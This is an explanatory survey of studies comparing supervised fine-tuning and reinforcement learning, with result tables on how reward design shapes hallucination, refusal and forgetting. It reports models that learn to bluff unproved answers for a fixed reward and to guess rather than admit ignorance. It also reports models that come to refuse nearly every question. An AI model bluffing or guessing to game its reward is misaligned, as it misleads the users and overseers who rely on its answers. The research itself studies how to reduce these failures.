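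Suppose the teacher's favourite way to say yes is "certainly". SFT raises the score of "certainly" on questions with features that are common in the new task. An old question may share those features even though its answer is no. The classifier outputs the highest-scoring expression, so its choice depends on this difference:

best "yes" score − best "no" score = difference due to meaning + difference due to style

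If the preference for "certainly" is strong enough, the style term outweighs the meaning term and the classifier gives the wrong answer. This can happen even though every training example was correct and the classifier has learned no new facts.

RL rewards all correct expressions equally. In the idealised case, with exact average updates, a classifier that starts with equal probabilities for the correct expressions keeps them equal. The RL update towards the right meaning is the SFT update multiplied by p, the probability of a correct answer. The same factor appears in the algebra for language models.

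Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can introduce errors in this way on an old task the classifier had mastered, while RL introduces none. The proof assumes that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other and that the new questions share features. The errors eventually disappear if SFT continues with small enough steps. In simulations with average updates, the gap between SFT and RL vanished when the teacher used all correct expressions equally often. With limited samples, RL also made errors, but fewer than SFT at every learning rate tested.

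The minimal-change labels in the digit task worked similarly, because they didn't force the network to favor one correct label over the others. Language models are more complicated, since they generate many tokens and already assign much higher probability to some outputs than others before the training starts. The proof shows that style can cause forgetting, but not how much of the loss in Llama or Qwen came from style.

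### The few tests that measure hallucination

Most of these experiments count correct answers rather than false ones. Shenfeld and colleagues included TruthfulQA, but only as one of six tests of abilities the model already had. POPE tests hallucination more directly by asking whether particular objects appear in an image. A model that claims to see an object that isn't there has hallucinated, but about the image rather than a remembered fact.

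Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested two Qwen2.5-VL models on POPE after training them to solve jigsaw puzzles. Each puzzle was a photograph cut into nine shuffled pieces, and neither model could solve any before training. They kept SFT as the method and changed the source of the answers. One set contained only the order of the pieces, another added reasoning by GPT-4o, and a third used correct reasoning the model itself had written during a GRPO run. The table gives percentages.

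| Training | Puzzles solved, 3B | POPE, 3B | Puzzles solved, 7B | POPE, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.9 | 0 | 86.2 |
| SFT, answers only | 53 | 85.9 | 80 | 16.3 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 70 | 69.4 | 78 | 74.1 |
| SFT, own reasoning from the GRPO run | 70 | 85.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 66 | 86.5 | 75 | 86.0 |

Replacing GPT-4o's reasoning with the model's own reasoning closed 94% of the POPE gap between SFT and GRPO for the smaller model and 76% for the larger one. Learning the order of jigsaw pieces teaches a model no facts about the world, so unknown facts are unlikely to have caused the gap. The score of 16.3 probably has a different cause. Guessing yes or no should score much higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

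This result supports the idea that external text can increase hallucination for reasons other than unknown facts, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for factual questions without images. Other models, not people, wrote the reasoning in the jigsaw experiment and the SFT answers in the experiments on Countdown, mathematics and chemistry. Human writing may be less like the model's own and do more damage. But human-written instruction datasets also cover many subjects, which may make a model less likely to treat every request like one narrow task. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on the general instructions in Alpaca, its factual accuracy ended only slightly below where it started.

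Lai and colleagues also found that a model can keep its accuracy on the trained tasks and still hallucinate more. When the model reasoned before answering, its POPE score was 86.6 before training, 81.4 after SFT and 88.5 after GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made training unstable, and it needed several restarts. Average accuracy on the seven trained tasks hardly changed (59.5% instead of 60.0%), but the POPE score with reasoning fell to 74.2, below the score after SFT. Without reasoning, the same model scored 87.6, up from 82.2 before training.

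## Experiments in which the reward decides whether hallucination rises or falls

Researchers can test whether learning from its own outputs is enough to make a model factual by keeping the RL set-up the same and changing only which answers are rewarded. If it were enough, RL would reduce hallucination whichever answers it rewarded.

### What a model falls back on when a question is unfamiliar

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled study of this kind in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They measured how unfamiliar a TriviaQA question was by sampling 12 answers from the pre-trained model and counting the wrong ones.

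The hypothesis is that the model struggles to learn the right answers to training examples it knows nothing about, but can still lower its average loss by learning the one kind of response that does best across all of them. After training, it would then give that kind of response whenever a question is unfamiliar.

Under SFT, the fallback should copy the answers in the unfamiliar training examples. When Kang and colleagues spread those answers evenly over options A to D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar MMLU questions approached an even spread. When half of the answers were B and half were C, the predictions approached that split. On TriviaQA, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions refused more often as test questions became less familiar. The refusals of another model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, were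 unrelated to what it knew.

Under RL, a model should respond to unfamiliar questions in whatever way earns the most reward on average. Kang and colleagues trained models on their own outputs, with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied only the reward for refusing. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average. When a refusal earned −3, guessing was better, and the models increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When a refusal earned 0, they increasingly refused.

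### When the reward model doesn't know either

For long answers, checking every claim during RL is slow and expensive, so developers often use a reward model instead. But a reward model is itself a language model, and it may lack the knowledge to judge whether a claim is true. Kang and colleagues found that it also learns a default for unfamiliar claims, scoring them high if the unfamiliar answers in its training data were all true and low if they were all false.

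They expected undeserved high rewards to do more harm, because RL then teaches the model to invent more. To avoid this, they trained a reward model they call conservative on samples from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Most of what Llama writes about things it doesn't know is false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The standard reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, which contain many true claims that Llama doesn't know. FActScore's fact-checker labelled both sets, giving +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one.

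The table shows the average share of true facts in the trained models' answers.

| Training | Biographies | Plots of books and films |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two RL runs used the same prompts, settings and starting model. Changing the reward model accounts for 11 of the 17 points between SFT and the best RL run on biographies, and 26 of the 35 points on plots. The best RL model wrote at least as many true facts as the SFT model, so the gain didn't come only from writing less. The reward model's training data therefore also matters, because text from a more knowledgeable model can train it to give high scores to claims it can't check.

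### Guessing at 10% confidence

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards. The right-or-wrong reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including a refusal. The three-way reward differs only in giving 0 for a refusal. If a model is 10% sure that Ada Brandt founded the museum, guessing her name earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 on average under both rewards.

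| Reward | Guess | Refuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | −0.8 | −1 | guess |
| Three-way | −0.8 | 0 | refuse |

In general, guessing pays once the model's confidence exceeds

(reward for refusing − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a correct answer − reward for a wrong answer)

This threshold is 0% for the right-or-wrong reward, so even a hopeless guess is never worse than refusing. It is 50% for the three-way reward and 60% for Kang and colleagues' version in which refusals earn 0.

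GRPO applies the same logic within each group of samples. With the right-or-wrong reward, if any sample is right, training discourages refusals exactly as much as wrong answers. The three-way reward made the refusal more likely in the first museum example, where no sample was right. But under the same reward, if five of eight samples are right, one is a refusal and two are wrong, the average reward is 0.375, so training discourages the refusal. The model therefore learns to answer questions it usually gets right without anyone labelling those questions as known.

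### The same questions under different rewards

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward and several kinds of SFT. For two of the SFT methods, R-Tuning and RFT, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question unknown if all of them were wrong. R-Tuning trains on "I don't know" for unknown questions and on the dataset's answers for the rest. Their version of RFT trains on the model's own reasoning, ending in "I don't know" for unknown questions and in the correct answer for the others.

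The table gives results on CRAG's test questions when the models had no documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 40% |
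| Llama 3.1 8B | RFT with refusals | 40.4% | 48.1% | 11.5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL, right-or-wrong | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL, three-way | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 24.3% | 75.7% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | 63.6% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RFT with refusals | 29.9% | 46.7% | 23.4% | 39% |
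| Qwen2.5 7B | RL, right-or-wrong | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RL, three-way | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | 74% |

RL with the right-or-wrong reward made both models hallucinate more than they did before training. Llama gained 2.7 points of accuracy but stopped refusing to answer, and its wrong answers rose by 12.7 points.

Right-or-wrong RL still produced fewer wrong answers than SFT, by 13.9 points for Llama and 11.2 for Qwen. Switching to the three-way reward reduced wrong answers by another 40.9 points for Llama and 55.8 for Qwen. The change in reward therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in hallucination between SFT and three-way RL for Llama, and more than four-fifths for Qwen. It also lowered the share of correct answers, by 4.1 points for Llama and 10.4 for Qwen.

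The SFT results may look worse than they should because SFT seems to have damaged the models' reasoning. In one version of the experiment, Llama had documents to consult during training. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 83.0% to 16.3% after SFT but was 84.6% after three-way RL.

Wei and colleagues also tried refusal rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which move the threshold for guessing to 25% and 75%. Llama, with documents, refused 15.4% of questions at −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5. However, the size of the reward had less effect when Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with three models on three question sets in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the same three rewards. Whether a refusal earns more than a wrong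 answer seems to matter more than the size of the difference.

How correctness is checked also matters. When Wei and colleagues used simple matching rules instead of a model to judge answers, Llama refused to answer almost every question. On CRAG, 3.6% of its responses were wrong and none were correct.

### Reasoning models that stop admitting ignorance

Much of the RL behind reasoning models rewards only correct final answers, mainly in mathematics and code. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models this way on competition mathematics, and refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell, in some cases by 80% or more. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that lacked necessary information, and rewarded "I don't know" only on those problems.

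This small change greatly increased refusals on the SelfAware questions used in this test, such as where all aliens live, none of which has a known answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused 1% of them after ordinary RL and 70% after RL with the altered problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%, while its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. Because the test included no answerable questions, the results don't measure how often the models would refuse factual questions they could answer.

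The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Its refusal rate rose from 0% to 4% on one test. It may have produced too few refusals for RL to reinforce, as Goldberg predicted. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that teaching refusals by SFT before RL can help if done carefully.

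Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared released models and also found more hallucination in reasoning models. On HaluEval, DeepSeek-V3 identified the correct answer 70.6% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 51.8%. But some of the worst results came from smaller models that had learned to reason by SFT on R1's text. One 7-billion-parameter model of this kind answered 6.9% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully. RL on a model's own outputs can't explain that score, so the finding that "reasoning models hallucinate more" is weak evidence against RL.

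Li and Ng's training experiment is more informative. They checked each sentence of the model's reasoning against Wikipedia passages. They penalized sentences that contradicted the passages, even if the final answer was right, and rewarded supported sentences, even if the final answer was wrong. With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's HaluEval score rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. GRPO on the same data, with a reward only for the final answer, led to a lower HaluEval score and reasoning that was less factual but about as long.

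### Credit for refusing, with everything else unchanged

A factuality reward sometimes works through something other than the facts it checks. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model credit for supported claims in its reasoning, plus +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They then repeated the training with the refusal reward changed from +1 to −1. The table shows results on 300 SimpleQA questions, with the share of correct answers calculated from the other columns.

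| Training | Wrong | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| RL, refusal earns +1 | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| RL, refusal earns −1 | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |
| SFT | 83.3% | 9.0% | 7.7% |

When the reward gave credit for refusing, the model turned about a quarter of its wrong answers into refusals but answered no more questions correctly. Without that credit, the reduction in wrong answers disappeared. The SFT model gave more correct answers and more wrong answers than any other model. Training that rewarded supported reasoning but not the final answer left 80.7% of answers wrong. The exact rates depend on how the researchers sample answers. For example, the untrained model was wrong 62.5% of the time when they sampled with some randomness.

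Even a small reward for refusing can have a large effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so a guess at 10% confidence has the same expected reward as a refusal. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%, and its refusals rose from almost none to 40%. In another model they tracked, wrong answers fell sharply within the first 40 training steps, while accuracy rose mostly afterwards, so RL seems to teach a model to refuse faster than it improves recall.

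On SimpleQA, where Qwen3-4B knew very little, it ended up refusing about 94% of questions. Its biographies also shrank from 16.6 claims to 5.2 on average, counting refusals as zero, while the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%. Correct claims per prompt therefore fell from about 4.8 to 2.7, and false ones from about 11.8 to 2.5.

### A reward that pays the same but checks nothing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, separated the size of a reward from whether it depends on the truth. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for answering "yes" without a valid proof, even when the statement did not follow. It received a reward for "no" only if it listed everything that did follow, which a program checked.

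In a control experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded "no" at random, as often as the untrained model's lists had been valid. The two reward schemes therefore gave the same average reward at the start of training, and the model learned from its own outputs under both. They set the average reward for "no" at 95% of the reward for an unproved "yes", so bluffing earned a slightly higher reward at first.

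All four models trained with the real check moved towards bluffing and then recovered, ending up correctly answering "no" on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the statement did not follow. All four trained with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. The real check, unlike random rewards, gave better lists higher rewards, so "no" could become the higher-reward answer before the model stopped giving it.

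These puzzles don't test factual recall, but Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar threshold when they rewarded "I don't know" on grade-school mathematics. The untrained model got 70% of its attempted answers right. As long as a refusal earned less than 70% of the reward for a correct answer, no run ended with the model refusing nearly every question.

### Giving supervised fine-tuning a chance to refuse

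In most comparisons, then, RL provides information that SFT lacks. RL scores every answer the model writes and often rewards refusals, while contractors' demonstrations provide neither kind of feedback. A fairer comparison would also teach the SFT model to refuse when it doesn't know the answer.

R-Tuning does this, and it gave Llama a wrong-answer rate of 39.5%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary SFT. But models trained with R-Tuning refused less selectively than those trained with three-way RL. Qwen refused three times as many questions after R-Tuning as before training, yet its accuracy on the questions it answered was about the same (40%, compared with 39%).

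The two methods also used different standards for refusing. Wei and colleagues taught the SFT models to refuse a question only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, at least one of those samples would almost certainly be correct, so SFT taught the model to answer, while the three-way reward favoured refusing. Some of RL's lead may come from its stricter standard for answering rather than from the algorithm.

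One of their extra experiments gives RL the same labels as the SFT methods. It rewards a refusal only on questions labelled unknown and a correct answer only on the others. The table gives results for Llama with documents to consult, and its averages cover CRAG and three question sets the models did not train on.

| Training | Wrong, CRAG | Correct, CRAG | Wrong, average | Correct, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
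| RFT with refusals | 48.8% | 45.1% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| R-Tuning | 33.1% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| RL, same labels | 30.6% | 58.0% | 38.3% | 50.0% |
| RL, three-way | 19.4% | 56.6% | 18.8% | 44.4% |

On CRAG, R-Tuning gave 13.7 points more wrong answers than three-way RL. RL with the same labels as R-Tuning closed only 2.5 points of that gap, and changing the reward closed the rest. On the average, RL with the same labels closed 10.5 points of a 30.0-point gap, and changing the reward again closed the rest. RL with the same labels also gave about 10 points more correct answers than R-Tuning, so its advantage did not come only from refusing. The RFT model learned from its own text and the same labels but did worse than R-Tuning, which is further evidence that a static set of a model's own outputs is not enough.

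Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments allow a comparison of three-way RL and R-Tuning that accounts for refusals. In five of the nine combinations of model and question set, three-way RL answered more questions than R-Tuning and got a smaller share of its answers wrong. In the other four, the method that answered fewer questions also made fewer errors. The experiments' version of R-Tuning still trained models on the correct answers to unknown questions, a practice that Schulman considered harmful.

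They also compared each method with the untrained model, using a filter to withhold that model's least certain answers. The filter samples several answers to a question and measures how well they agree in meaning. When the filtered model answered as many questions as R-Tuning, 23.6% of its answers were wrong, compared with 29.0% for R-Tuning. When it answered as many as three-way RL, it was wrong 31.3% of the time, compared with 26.9% for RL.

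RL did better than the filter because it also corrected some of the wrong answers, not because it was better at selecting which questions to refuse. About 84% of the questions that RL refused were ones the untrained model had got wrong, compared with about 85% for the filter. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models with a right-or-wrong reward and left refusing to a separate classifier that uses the model's internal activations. At the same answer rate as three-way RL, 26.0% of these models' answers were wrong. A reward that encourages guessing can still produce a reliable system if something outside the model controls which guesses are shown.
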